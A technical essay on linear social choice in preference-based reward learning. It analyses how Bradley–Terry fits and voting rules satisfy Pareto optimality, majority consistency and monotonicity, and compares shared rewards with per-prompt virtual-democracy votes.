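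The violation arises because, on each of the three pairs in the calculation, two voters gain a little and the third loses a lot, with a different loser each time. This is a familiar objection to majority voting. Identifying the violation doesn't require comparing one person's gains with another's, because everyone prefers (1, 1, 1) to d. The electorate is contrived, and the result would be milder if voters' losses were closer in size to the majority's gains. With two features and an odd number of voters in a half-plane, the conflict can't force a rule to violate PO, because the median voter's vector produces the PMC ranking and lies in the cone.

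### The mean voter

A compromise between majority and unanimity is to require that θ respect every preference that more than a fixed fraction of the voters share, with the fraction set between one half and one.

Centerpoints give a fraction that works for every electorate. *Optimal Algorithms for Geometric Centers and Depth* (2019) describes a centerpoint of n points in k dimensions as a point for which every half-space containing it also contains at least n/(k + 1) of them. If some direction has a positive inner product with every voter's vector, rescaling the vectors to make those inner products equal puts them in a flat space of d − 1 dimensions without changing anyone's preferences. If θ is a centerpoint of the rescaled vectors, then for any direction θ does not prefer, at least n/d voters do not prefer it either. So θ prefers every direction that more than a 1 − 1/d fraction of voters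 prefer.

This fraction is one half for two features, which matches the median voter, and two thirds for three. For 768 features it is 99.87 per cent, which is barely weaker than unanimity. No rule can guarantee a lower one for all electorates. With d linearly independent voters, there are d directions that each lower one voter's utility by d and raise every other voter's by one. All but one of the voters prefer each direction, but the sum of the directions lowers every voter's utility by one.

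Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, gave conditions under which no alternative can beat the mean voter's favourite outcome under a 64 per cent majority rule, regardless of the number of dimensions. The most useful condition here is that the distribution of voters' vectors has a log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm is a concave function. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex regions meet this condition. The exact threshold for it is 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 per cent.

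For linear voters, the argument covers every pair of candidates as well as the favourite. Given a direction x, each voter v has a score $\langle v, x\rangle$ and prefers x if the score is positive. The scores also have a log-concave density, by a theorem of Prékopa, and their mean is $\langle \bar v, x\rangle$, where $\bar v$ is the average of the voters' vectors. In a one-dimensional log-concave distribution, at most 63.2 per cent of the population lies above the mean. The extreme case is an exponential distribution with its long tail on the low side. If $\bar v$ doesn't prefer x, the mean score is zero or less, so at most 63.2 per cent of voters prefer x. Taking θ = $\bar v$ therefore respects every larger majority, whatever the number of features. It also satisfies PO, as any average of the voters does.

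Log-concave densities have a single peak and thin tails, so the condition excludes electorates split into two separate camps, where aggregation is most contentious. If 70 per cent of voters gain 1 from some change and 30 per cent lose 3, the mean is −0.2, so the average voter opposes a change that 70 per cent want. In the four-candidate election, the averaged vector reverses the majority's entire ranking, although two thirds of the voters support that ranking on every pair. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because three isolated voters don't have a log-concave density.

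The guarantee also depends on the lengths of the voters' vectors, which ballots do not record. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which gives the direction (2, −1) a positive score. If the second voter's vector is (0, 3) instead, that voter's preferences are unchanged, but the average becomes (0.5, 1.5), which gives the same direction a negative score. Both averages lie in the cone, so PO holds for either. The 63 per cent guarantee is less robust to rescaling, which moves the mean and can also destroy log-concavity.

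*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) removes the ambiguity by giving every voter a vector of length 1. This makes the mean well defined and easier to estimate from comparisons, but Caplin and Nalebuff's theorem no longer applies directly, because a distribution on the surface of a sphere has no density in $\mathbb{R}^d$. One could rescale the vectors to lie in a flat space, as for the centerpoint, and check for log-concavity there. But different ways of flattening give different means, and the guarantee holds for each only if the corresponding density is log-concave. The centerpoint's weaker guarantee avoids this problem because it depends only on how many voters prefer each direction.

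## How the training comparisons decide what happens to unseen candidates

Pareto optimality (PO) over the whole feature space requires the fitted θ to lie in the cone generated by the voters' vectors. A developer sees only the voters' answers about particular pairs, not the vectors themselves. Two developers with the same annotators can therefore fit different values of θ by asking about different pairs, and one may lie in the cone while the other doesn't.

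### How each comparison pulls on θ

Let x be the difference vector of a training pair, and let q(x) be the share of its judges who prefer the direction x. A Bradley–Terry fit predicts the share σ(⟨θ, x⟩), where σ is the logistic function. At the minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, which means that

$$\sum_x \big(q(x)-\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)\big)\,x = 0.$$

A comparison moves θ towards x when the predicted share is too small and away from x when it is too large. If no θ reproduces all the shares, the errors, each multiplied by its difference vector, must sum to zero. Long or frequent difference vectors count for more in this sum, so a small error on one of them can offset a large error on a short or rare one.

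Because disagreement keeps θ short, fitting one comparison better can mean fitting another worse, and long comparisons can outweigh short ones. In the one-voter example from Hollender and Kraiczy, with θ fixed at length 1 and c at (−0.01, 0.01), θ must point more than 45 degrees away from the first axis to rank c above b, as the voter does. The fitted θ points only a quarter of a degree away, because the two comparisons with a are about 70 times as long as the one between b and c.

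Changing the training data changes the result, even though the voter and the candidates stay the same. If the training set contains 67 copies of the comparison between b and c, the fitted θ passes 45 degrees and ranks all three candidates correctly. Rescaling every difference vector to length 1 also gives the correct ranking with only one copy of each comparison, and puts θ at about 47 degrees.

### When comparisons cover every direction equally

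Hollender and Kraiczy prove that balanced data can guarantee PO over the whole feature space. In their idealised setting, every voter judges every direction in $\mathbb{R}^d$ equally often, and all difference vectors have length 1. Any θ that minimises the loss then satisfies the axiom, provided that at least two voters have different directions and that the penalty ℓ is

- convex and never decreasing;
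- bounded below;
- differentiable, with ℓ′(0) > 0.

The Bradley–Terry penalty meets these conditions. Requiring two different directions ensures that a minimum exists, since a lone voter's loss can keep falling as θ grows. Lengths may also vary within fixed bounds, as long as their distribution is the same for every direction and every voter.

The proof relies on the symmetry of the data. Among all θ of a given length, voter i's loss depends only on the angle between θ and $v_i$, and a smaller angle gives a smaller loss. If θ and θ′ have equal length and θ′ is closer to $v_i$, we can rotate the space so that θ lands on θ′. The rotation leaves the uniform data unchanged but moves the half of the sphere that the voter prefers. The two losses then differ only in a narrow set of directions where θ′ agrees with the voter and the rotated θ doesn't. Each of these directions adds ℓ(−s) to the loss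 of θ′ and the larger amount ℓ(s) to the loss of θ, for some s > 0.

Now suppose that θ reverses a unanimous preference for some x of length 1, so that ⟨θ, x⟩ < 0. Hollender and Kraiczy rotate θ towards x until its inner product with every voter has increased. A reflection does this in one step:

$$\theta' = \theta - 2\langle\theta,x\rangle\,x, \qquad \langle v_i,\theta'\rangle = \langle v_i,\theta\rangle - 2\langle\theta,x\rangle\langle v_i,x\rangle > \langle v_i,\theta\rangle.$$

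Reflection preserves length, so θ′ makes a smaller angle with every voter and has a lower loss for each. Therefore θ was not a minimum. If θ only ties the unanimous pair, moving x slightly turns the tie into a reversal without breaking unanimity. And θ = 0 can't be the minimum, because a small step in a unanimous direction lowers the loss.

For the Bradley–Terry penalty, the same symmetry gives the direction of θ exactly. The directions that voter i prefers average to a multiple of $v_i/\lVert v_i\rVert$, with the same multiple for everyone, while the model's predictions contribute a multiple of θ. The gradient condition then makes θ point along

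$$\sum_i \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

So ideal data yield the mean voter, with every voter's vector scaled to length 1.

This also shows why pairwise majority consistency (PMC) fails even with ideal data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it fails for every strictly convex penalty that meets the conditions above. Suppose 51 per cent of voters are at (1, 0) and 49 per cent at (0, 1). PMC over the whole space requires the direction (1, 0), but the Bradley–Terry fit points along (0.51, 0.49). For other penalties, the fit lies on the diagonal by symmetry when the groups are equal, and it moves continuously as their sizes change, so it can't jump to the majority's direction at 50 per cent. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that such a jump is desirable, so they don't treat this failure as a reason to reject loss-based training.

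### When lengths depend on direction

Uniform directions aren't enough if comparisons are systematically longer in some directions than in others. Hollender and Kraiczy show this with lengths that follow an ellipse slightly taller than it is wide, and two voters with nearly opposite vectors and nearly equal weights. (They report that GPT-6 completed the proof, which they then checked.)

Suppose, for instance, that vertical difference vectors are 10 per cent longer than horizontal ones. One voter has 51 per cent of the weight and a vector at 45 degrees. The other has 49 per cent and a vector at 224.994 degrees, almost exactly opposite. Their cone runs anticlockwise from the first vector to the second. The Bradley–Terry fit points at about 44.2 degrees, just outside the cone, and reverses every preference that the two voters share. However, they agree on only about one pair in 31,000, so the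 example rules out a general guarantee but is not evidence that such reversals are common.

The longer vertical comparisons turn θ away from the vertical, which the budget explanation wouldn't lead one to expect. When voters are almost evenly split, θ is short, σ(s) is close to ½ + s/4, and the gradient condition becomes an ordinary least-squares regression of voting margins on difference vectors:

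$$\theta \approx 4\Big(\sum_x x\,x^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\sum_x\big(q(x)-\tfrac12\big)\,x.$$

The sum on the right grows linearly with the length of the comparison vectors, while the matrix grows with its square. When the vertical vectors are longer, a smaller vertical weight is enough to predict the same split. So θ turns toward long comparisons when a fixed limit on its own length binds, as in the one-voter example, but can turn away from them when only disagreement limits its length.

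θ can stay in the voters' cone even when the data are not uniform. Suppose the difference vectors come from applying an invertible matrix A to uniformly distributed directions z. Since ⟨θ, Az⟩ = ⟨Aᵀθ, z⟩, this is equivalent to fitting uniform data with Aᵀθ in place of θ and $A^{\top}v_i$ in place of each $v_i$. The theorem then places Aᵀθ in the cone of the vectors $A^{\top}v_i$, so θ is in the cone of the original $v_i$. For a Bradley–Terry fit, the same argument covers difference vectors with any non-degenerate normal distribution centred on zero. In that case, θ points along $\sum_i v_i/s_i$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of voter i's reward differences across the training pairs.

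In data of this kind, normalisation can create a PO violation that the raw data didn't have. The long directions are also the common ones, and these two imbalances offset each other. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes only the imbalance in length, so the other is no longer offset. Hollender and Kraiczy don't examine whether differences between real embeddings come close to such a distribution.

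### Normalising and reweighting the data

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest normalising lengths, reweighting comparisons to even out their directions and, in the worst case, collecting more data. Normalising helps in the earlier four-candidate election, where the Bradley–Terry fit put c above c′ against a unanimous vote. Although c′ lies very close to c, normalising gives the comparison between them the same length as the others, and θ moves from about (0.36, 0.17) to about (−0.40, 2.02). The new vector lies in the voters' cone, so it satisfies PO over the whole plane. But PMC still fails, because the new ranking is b ≻ a ≻ c′ ≻ c and two of the three voters prefer a to b.

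The repair also depends on how often each comparison occurs. If each disputed comparison appears nine times as often as the comparison between c′ and c, the normalised fit again ranks c above c′. A developer would therefore have to reweight the comparisons as well as normalise.

Normalising can also amplify noise from comparisons between similar responses. Real annotators, unlike ideal linear voters, are probably less consistent about these comparisons than about those between very different responses, but normalising gives both the same influence.

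To detect uneven directions, Hollender and Kraiczy suggest applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest and least variation, to the normalised difference vectors. This can reveal an imbalance but can't rule one out. For example, if all comparisons in the plane have difference vector (1, 0) or (0, 1), in equal numbers, the analysis finds equal variation in every direction. If two voters are at (1, 10) and one is at (−10, −1), the vote on each comparison is two to one, so θ = (0.69, 0.69). All three voters prefer a candidate at (−1, 0.5) to one at the origin, yet θ gives the first a reward of −0.35 and the second a reward of 0.

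Reweighting is harder with hundreds of features, because most directions have no comparison near them, and no weight can make up for missing data. It is also unclear whether uniform coverage is the right target, because stretching one coordinate of the embedding changes which sets of directions count as uniform but leaves every voter's preferences unchanged. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether an embedding space has a natural standard of balance, or whether the guarantee should reflect the comparisons that matter in a given application.

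They also leave open how many comparisons a finite sample needs. An exact guarantee is impossible when there are fewer voters than features. For example, three principles in a space of 768 features generate a cone with only three dimensions, and random error in the data will almost certainly push θ out of it. A useful bound would therefore have to limit how often the fit reverses unanimous preferences.

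A rough calculation suggests that reversals of unanimous preferences could be quite rare. If three principles have perpendicular vectors, and θ is their average plus an error one tenth as long and perpendicular to all three, then θ reverses about one in 3,000 of the directions that all three prefer. With d features and N comparisons in random directions, the relative error is proportional to $\sqrt{d/N}$. Reducing it to one tenth with 768 features takes roughly 50,000 comparisons, each judged by all three principles. Real comparisons don't point in random directions, so the number needed in practice could be much larger.

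### How much each annotator counts

The gradient condition also determines how much influence each annotator has. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* considers a deployed model that chooses between two responses with probability σ(⟨θ, x⟩). It summarises the model by its impact, a vector averaged over the pairs that the model faces in use:

$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)-\tfrac12\big)\,x\big].$$

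Voter i's expected gain over a model that flips a coin is the inner product of $v_i$ with this vector. If the pairs in deployment have the same distribution as those in training, the gradient condition lets us replace the predicted shares with the annotators' actual ones:

$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(q(x)-\tfrac12\big)\,x\big].$$

The fitted model therefore has the same average effect on every voter as picking one annotator at random for each query, with probability proportional to the number of labels they supplied on that kind of query, and following their choice. Someone who supplied 2 per cent of the labels on every kind of query has the same average influence as if they decided 2 per cent of the queries. If a developer lets annotators work as many hours as they like, annotators can choose their own voting weight. The equivalence holds only on average, since the model's choice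 probabilities on a single query can differ from the annotators' shares.

An annotator's influence depends on how decisive they are as well as how many labels they provide. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators with longer vectors answer more consistently and influence the fit more. When all the vectors are short, θ is close to their average, weighted by each annotator's share of the labels. When they are very long, answers become deterministic and further length makes no difference. The paper shows that between these extremes an annotator always gains by overstating the strength of their preferences, so no report is optimal. In the deterministic limit, only the direction of each choice counts, so overstating no longer helps, and no annotator can gain by misreporting in any other way.

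Choosing a random person's preferred model gives everyone equal influence, but the paper proves that it can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. This happens when a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose. The losses were limited in four datasets on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and responses from language models. But in the language-model data, which had 2,387 annotators and 15 features, both the pooled fit and the model that maximised total welfare left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would have. A developer can set a minimum welfare for everyone, which amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

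To choose such weights, the developer must know who gave each label. Weighting the labels can then produce any weighted average of the annotators' vectors. The paper claims that without this information, reweighting the queries can recover at most one θ. The claim holds when some θ reproduces the pooled shares on every query. When annotators disagree, there is often no such θ, and changing the mix of queries then changes the fitted θ, as repeating the disputed comparisons did in the four-candidate election.

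### Preferring a candidate can lower its reward

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, call a model monotone if a candidate's reward never falls when someone adds a comparison that favours that candidate as strongly as possible, or changes an existing comparison in its favour. Bradley–Terry fits with a small penalty on large rewards have this property when there are no features, but can violate it when candidates share features.

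If candidate a has features (1, 0) and b has features (2, 0), preferring a to b pushes $\theta_1$ down. This lowers a's reward, which is $\theta_1$, and lowers b's reward by twice as much, so a gains relative to b. But a third candidate at (0, 1) keeps its reward, so it gains relative to a.

Whether a's reward falls depends on where the origin lies. If the origin were at the midpoint between a and b, a's reward would rise instead. Moving the origin there adds the same amount to every candidate's reward, so the differences between rewards don't change. The loss against the third candidate is therefore real, because it doesn't depend on the origin. In some arrangements, no linear reward can avoid such a loss. If candidates c, a and b sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, a's reward is always the average of the other two, so raising a's reward relative to b's also raises c's relative to a's by the same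 amount.

A formula for the effect of one additional comparison explains both results. For a small added weight on "a over b", the fitted θ moves by a positive multiple of

$$H^{-1}(x_a-x_b),$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The lead of a over b changes by the same multiple of $(x_a-x_b)^{\top}H^{-1}(x_a-x_b)$, which is positive because H is positive definite at a strict minimum. The reward of a itself changes by a multiple of $x_a^{\top}H^{-1}(x_a-x_b)$, which can have either sign.

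In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) prove that the first of these effects holds for a broad class of models, including non-linear ones. They also trained six Llama language models on preference data and recorded the scores of each pair of responses before and after single training steps. A step sometimes lowered the score of the preferred response or raised the score of the rejected one. These models aren't linear in fixed features, so the experiment doesn't test the linear theory, but it shows that the same kind of reversal occurs in non-linear models too.

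Fageot and colleagues look for embeddings that rule it out. With two candidates, monotonicity holds exactly when they share the same features or

$$\langle x_a,x_b\rangle \le \min\big(\lVert x_a\rVert^2,\lVert x_b\rVert^2\big).$$

The example above fails because the inner product, 2, exceeds the smaller squared length, 1. With a single feature and any number of candidates, all the positive values must be equal, and so must all the negative ones. This almost rules out graded features like length or politeness.

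For larger sets of candidates, they give a sufficient condition based on the matrix of inner products between all the feature vectors. When any positive multiple of the identity matrix is added to this matrix, the inverse of the result must have no positive entries off the diagonal and a positive sum in every row. They call such embeddings diffusion embeddings, because the equations then describe heat spreading through a network. A vote for a over b acts as a pump moving heat from b to a. No other candidate can become warmer than a, so these embeddings also protect a's lead over every third candidate.

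Disjoint categories satisfy the condition. If each video belongs to one channel, its reward can be the sum of a channel score and an individual score, and a new video can start with its channel's score. But overlapping categories can break monotonicity. In one of the researchers' examples, five candidates have one set of categories that groups 1, 2 and 3, and another that groups 3, 4 and 5. Either set alone preserves monotonicity, but with both, adding a vote for 2 over 3 can lower 2's reward. The vote lowers the rewards of 4 and 5 along with that of 3, and earlier comparisons keep 2's reward close to those of 4 and 5, so it falls too. All five feature vectors have the same length, so giving every embedding equal length doesn't prevent this.

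In simulations with up to 15 candidates and 15 features, random embeddings usually guaranteed monotonicity when there were many features relative to the number of candidates, and rarely did when candidates greatly outnumbered features. A reward model scores far more responses than it has features, so its embedding is unlikely to guarantee monotonicity by chance.

Giving every candidate a feature of its own, with enough weight relative to the shared features, restores monotonicity for any particular set of comparisons. But a candidate's own feature adds nothing to its reward until someone compares that candidate, so the more the reward relies on these features, the less information it gives about candidates that nobody has compared.

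## New prompts: one shared reward or a separate vote each time

A deployed language model receives prompts that no annotator has seen. A developer can score the responses with a single θ, fitted to everyone's comparisons and applied to every prompt. Alternatively, the developer can fit a model of each annotator, predict how each would rank the new responses, and hold a vote on that prompt alone. This second approach, called virtual democracy, is older than linear social choice and doesn't need one linear reward to produce all the collective rankings.

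### Pairs from different prompts

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* writes Φ(x, y) for the features of response y to prompt x. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so only differences within a prompt affect their answers. Suppose that some features g(x) depend on the prompt alone, such as its topic, while the others, h(x, y), also depend on the response. With weights α on g and β on h,

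$$\langle\theta,\Phi(x,y_1)-\Phi(x,y_2)\rangle = \langle\alpha,g(x)-g(x)\rangle+\langle\beta,h(x,y_1)-h(x,y_2)\rangle = \langle\beta,h(x,y_1)-h(x,y_2)\rangle.$$

The weights α cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so such comparisons can never reveal them. The weights also don't affect which response is best, because they add the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* assumes that a developer can find a prompt and two responses whose difference vector points in any chosen direction. No such pair exists for a direction that changes a prompt-only feature, so the developer must remove these features before the assumption can hold.

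The axioms on a fixed list don't reflect this distinction. In the model of Ge and colleagues, every voter ranks all the prompt–response pairs together, so PO and PMC also cover responses to different prompts. Nobody has to choose between such responses, but they can still affect the result. In the following election, the first feature describes the response, and the second is 0 for prompt A and 1 for prompt B.

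| Candidate | Feature vector | Voter 1 (1, −2) | Voter 2 (1, 2) | Voter 3 (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ (prompt A) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $a_2$ (prompt A) | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| $b_1$ (prompt B) | (0.1, 1) | −1.9 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| $b_2$ (prompt B) | (−0.1, 1) | −2.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Two of the three voters prefer $a_1$ to $a_2$, and two prefer $b_1$ to $b_2$. Any θ with a positive first weight agrees with both majorities. Majorities also prefer $a_2$ to $b_1$ and $b_1$ to $a_1$, which completes a cycle, so PMC does not constrain the result. Under LCPO, which fills the ranking from the top by number of rivals beaten, $a_2$ and $b_1$ tie for the highest score with two wins each. If $a_2$ wins the tie, the first weight must be negative, and the ranking goes against the majority on both prompts. The voters' weights on the prompt feature differ enough to create the cycle, even though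 those weights never affect a choice that anyone will face.

Applying the axioms only within prompts makes more sense. The majority-based loss is easy to adapt by summing its penalties over pairs from the same prompt. If some θ agrees with every within-prompt majority, the earlier scaling argument shows that minimizing this loss will find one. LCPO is harder to adapt because it builds one ranking of the whole list.

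### One set of weights for every prompt

Even with the axioms restricted in this way, a shared θ links the rankings for different prompts. Suppose that length is the only feature, and that everyone wants a short answer to a quick factual question but a long answer to a request for instructions. If the long response is 400 words longer than the short one in both cases, the two difference vectors are identical. Every linear reward therefore scores the long response higher on both prompts or on neither. The same is true of every linear voter, so the model can't represent these people. If a developer fits a Bradley–Terry reward to equal numbers of both comparisons, length gets a weight of zero.

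*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) describes the general problem that a population can be unanimous on each of two issues and still not get its way on both when the permitted results link them. Ge and colleagues' assumption that voters are also linear rules this out, because any voter's own θ satisfies all the unanimous preferences.

We can fix this by letting the effect of length depend on the prompt. Let c(x) measure how technical a prompt x is, from 0 to 1. The two features are then the length ℓ of the response and the product cℓ, which is called an interaction feature because it depends on both the prompt and the response. Each extra unit of length is worth $\theta_1 + c\,\theta_2$ to a voter, so a voter with $(\theta_1, \theta_2) = (-1, 3)$ wants short answers to simple prompts and long answers to technical ones. The table gives this value for three voters and three prompts.

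| Prompt | c | Voter 1 (−1, 3) | Voter 2 (2, −3) | Voter 3 (−2, 0) | Majority wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick factual question | 0 | −1 | 2 | −2 | short |
| Request for instructions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | long |
| Specialist's question | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | short |

No linear reward matches the majority's preference on all three prompts. The value such a reward assigns to length at c = 0.5 is the average of its values at c = 0 and c = 1, so it can't be positive when both of those are negative. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons on each prompt scores the short response higher on all three, and so does the average of the three voters' vectors.

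A third feature, c²ℓ, removes this obstacle. The parameter vector (−1, 8, −8) then gives length weights of −1, 1 and −1 on the three prompts. In general, multiplying each of p prompt features by each of k response features gives pk interaction features, whose weights form a p × k matrix M. The reward is then g(x)ᵀM h(y), so the prompt features g(x) determine the weights on the response features h(y).

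Fitting separate weights for each kind of prompt requires more data. With 20 response features and 50 kinds of prompt, the model has 1,000 weights to fit. If 50,000 comparisons are spread evenly across the kinds, each set of 20 weights is fitted to 1,000 comparisons instead of all 50,000, which makes its random error about seven times as large. A new kind of prompt has no comparisons to fit. Keeping the plain response features alongside the interactions provides shared weights that can be used for such a prompt, but they may reflect a preference that doesn't apply to it. Real embeddings probably contain some interactions already, since the language model reads the prompt and the response together.

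### Voting systems that average the voters

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) applied virtual democracy to situations where a self-driving car can't avoid harming someone. Their data came from the Moral Machine website, where 1,303,778 people had made about 18 million choices between two outcomes of a brake failure. The researchers described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of people of each type and whether they were crossing legally.

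The system fits a parameter vector to each person's choices, using a model similar to Bradley–Terry but with normally distributed noise. It then averages the vectors, because a car can't combine information from millions of voters in the split second it has to decide. In a new dilemma, the averaged model gives each option an average score plus random noise. This produces a distribution over rankings, which the system treats as the ballots of a population.

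The researchers prove that the choice of voting rule then hardly matters. If a has a higher average score than b, any ranking with a above b is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in a ranking, must therefore include the option with the highest average score among its winners. So the system can choose that option directly. Despite its name, it applies one shared linear reward, the average of the fitted vectors, and never holds a vote between the individual models.

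On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model chose the same option as a Borda vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. But the test compares two uses of the same fitted models, so it doesn't show how well the averaged model matches people's actual votes. The dilemmas may also have been easy. Options sampled at random usually produce very similar preferences across countries, so *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), which also used Moral Machine data, generated options with high disagreement. It also cites research showing that averaging can underweight minorities.

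Another difficulty is that longer vectors have more influence on the average. People made about 14 comparisons each, fewer than the number of features, so a linear model can usually reproduce all of a person's answers. The likelihood then has no maximum, and the vector's length depends on the fitting procedure as well as the person.

### A separate vote on each decision

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, held a separate vote for each prompt. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers deliver donated food. For each donation, the system recommends a recipient from hundreds of organisations. Here, the donation is the prompt and the possible recipients are the responses. The distance a volunteer must drive depends on both, so it is a natural interaction feature.

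Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each built a model of their own views. When a donation arrives, each model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by Borda count. The staff who make the decision see the recommendations with explanations. On past donations, the system distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and building them exposed inconsistencies in managers' past decisions. These findings support the procedure as a whole, but they don't separate the effect of voting on each donation from that of consulting the participants at all.

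Separate votes are feasible on a larger scale than the food project, which had only a few dozen voters and no need for split-second decisions. For example, if a developer has linear models of 1,000 annotators with 768 features each, scoring 16 responses for every annotator takes about 12 million multiplications once the language model has computed the embeddings. That is very little computation compared with generating the responses. Scoring two options for all 1.3 million Moral Machine voters would take only about 60 million multiplications, if each voter's model reported its preferred option instead of a distribution over rankings.

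The main drawback is the data required. A developer needs to know who gave each answer and to have enough answers from each person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* notes that preference datasets typically don't identify the annotators.

### Which guarantees hold on a new prompt

A separate vote can return any ranking of the responses, so ordinary voting rules keep their classical properties. Copeland's rule satisfies PO and PMC on every new prompt, including prompts where the majority's ranking isn't linear. The table compares it with the Borda count and a shared reward that averages the voters' vectors. All entries are about predicted preferences, so a guarantee holds for real people only where the predictions are right.

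| Method | PO on each prompt | PMC on each prompt | Removing a losing response never changes the winner | No other set of answers is better for every voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Copeland vote on each prompt | yes | yes | no | no |
| Borda vote on each prompt | yes | no | no | no |

The fourth column is related to a condition that Noothigattu and colleagues call stability. Suppose a method selects winners from a set of options A, and at least one of those winners is in a subset B of A. The method is stable if, when it selects from B alone, it picks exactly the winners from A that are in B.

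In one example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half of the voters rank x ≻ u ≻ v ≻ y ≻ w and half rank y ≻ w ≻ x ≻ u ≻ v. The Borda count gives x an average of 3 points and y 2.5, so x wins. If u and v are removed, x averages 1 point and y 1.5, so y wins. Copeland's rule also switches from x to y. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that both rules are stable when applied to the averaged model, but this is because both then choose the option with the highest average score. Choosing by any fixed reward is stable in the same way, however a developer obtains the reward. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends their analysis to other definitions of when one option dominates another. It finds many stable voting rules, but leaves open how to prevent people from gaining by lying about their preferences.

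Instability is a practical problem for a developer who uses Borda scores as training rewards. The developer would sample several responses to a prompt and let the voters' models rank them. The same response could then get a different score depending on which others were in the sample, and the samples change as the language model learns.

A better voting rule probably can't remove this dependence. Qiu proves a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem for prompts that have at least three responses and whose rankings can be chosen freely. No method that works from a sample of people's rankings can meet three conditions for every population:

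- it respects unanimous preferences;
- its order of two responses depends only on how people rank those two;
- it settles on an order as the sample grows, unless the population is evenly split.

The averaged vector isn't a counterexample, because it also uses the strength of each voter's preferences.

The last column concerns all the prompts together. In the earlier case, three changes each benefit two of three voters by 1 and harm the third by 3, with a different loser each time. If each change is on a different prompt, separate majority votes adopt all three, although every voter would be better off with none. The averaged vector rejects each change because the change's average effect is negative. It can never choose a set of answers that is worse for everyone than some other set, since the other set would have a higher average total. This comparison treats the three prompts as equally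 important and assumes that a gain on one can make up for a loss on another, which may not be true if different users write them.

Neither approach protects a permanent minority. If the same 60 per cent of voters disagree with the other 40 per cent on every prompt, and all of them care equally, the averaged vector and separate majority votes both produce the larger group's choice every time. A rule that accounted for earlier results could let the smaller group decide some prompts.

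### Errors in the predictions

Voting on predicted preferences adds a source of error that ordinary elections don't have. Many participants in the food project answered up to 100 comparisons, and their models then predicted about 90 per cent of choices correctly, according to Noothigattu and colleagues.

Suppose 101 voters prefer a to b by 51 to 50, and the prediction of each voter's preference independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The predicted majority is wrong about 45 per cent of the time. With a 61 to 40 split, it is wrong about 0.3 per cent of the time.

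Kahng, Lee and colleagues prove in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that the Borda count is robust to such prediction errors and that no PMC rule is. A 2019 blog post of the same name quotes their explanation. If two candidates have very different Borda scores, prediction errors are unlikely to reverse their order. Under a PMC rule, errors can be likely to swap two candidates even when they are far apart in the ranking.

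This happens, for instance, when 51 voters rank ten responses in one order and 50 rank them in reverse. A PMC rule must return the order of the 51, even though each response beats those below it by only one vote. If the model of one voter in the majority gets that voter's ranking backwards, the whole result reverses. The Borda ranking reverses too, but the developer can see from its scores that the result is close, since the first response gets 459 points and the last gets 450.

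These results conflict with the importance that Ge and colleagues give to PMC, although Procaccia is an author of both papers. The two papers make different assumptions. PMC is attractive when a developer knows how people would vote. When the developer has only predictions, a predicted narrow majority may be wrong, so it is reasonable to prefer a rule that gives more weight to large margins. The averaged vector has a similar advantage if the errors in the individual vectors are independent and average to zero, because those errors then partly cancel. Errors that many models share, for example because the features omit something people care about, affect every method.

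### From sampled prompts to all prompts

Qiu asks how well a result based on sampled prompts represents people's preferences on all prompts. In the simplest version, each issue has two possible outcomes, like a prompt with two responses. Each data point records what one randomly chosen person prefers on one randomly chosen issue. The collective result must choose an outcome for every issue and belong to a set $\mathcal{C}$ of permitted results, such as those a linear reward can produce.

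Qiu measures a result by its agreement rate, the share of people who agree with it, averaged over all issues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agreement rate in the sample is within ε of the true rate for every result in $\mathcal{C}$ at once, provided that the number of comparisons is at least

$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\,V\left(\log V+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

Here c is an unspecified constant, unrelated to the prompt feature above, and V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of $\mathcal{C}$, the largest number of issues on which $\mathcal{C}$ contains every possible pattern of answers. For linear rewards, V equals d if the difference vectors span the feature space, by the earlier count of answer patterns. Adding interaction features therefore increases the data that the bound requires, and doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles it.

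The bound holds for all the permitted results at once, so it covers a reward fitted by any method, including Bradley–Terry. Qiu also shows that choosing the result with the highest agreement in the sample gives a true agreement rate within 2ε of the best in $\mathcal{C}$. For linear rewards, this is the linear Kemeny rule applied only to the sampled comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit minimises a different loss and may fall further short of the best.

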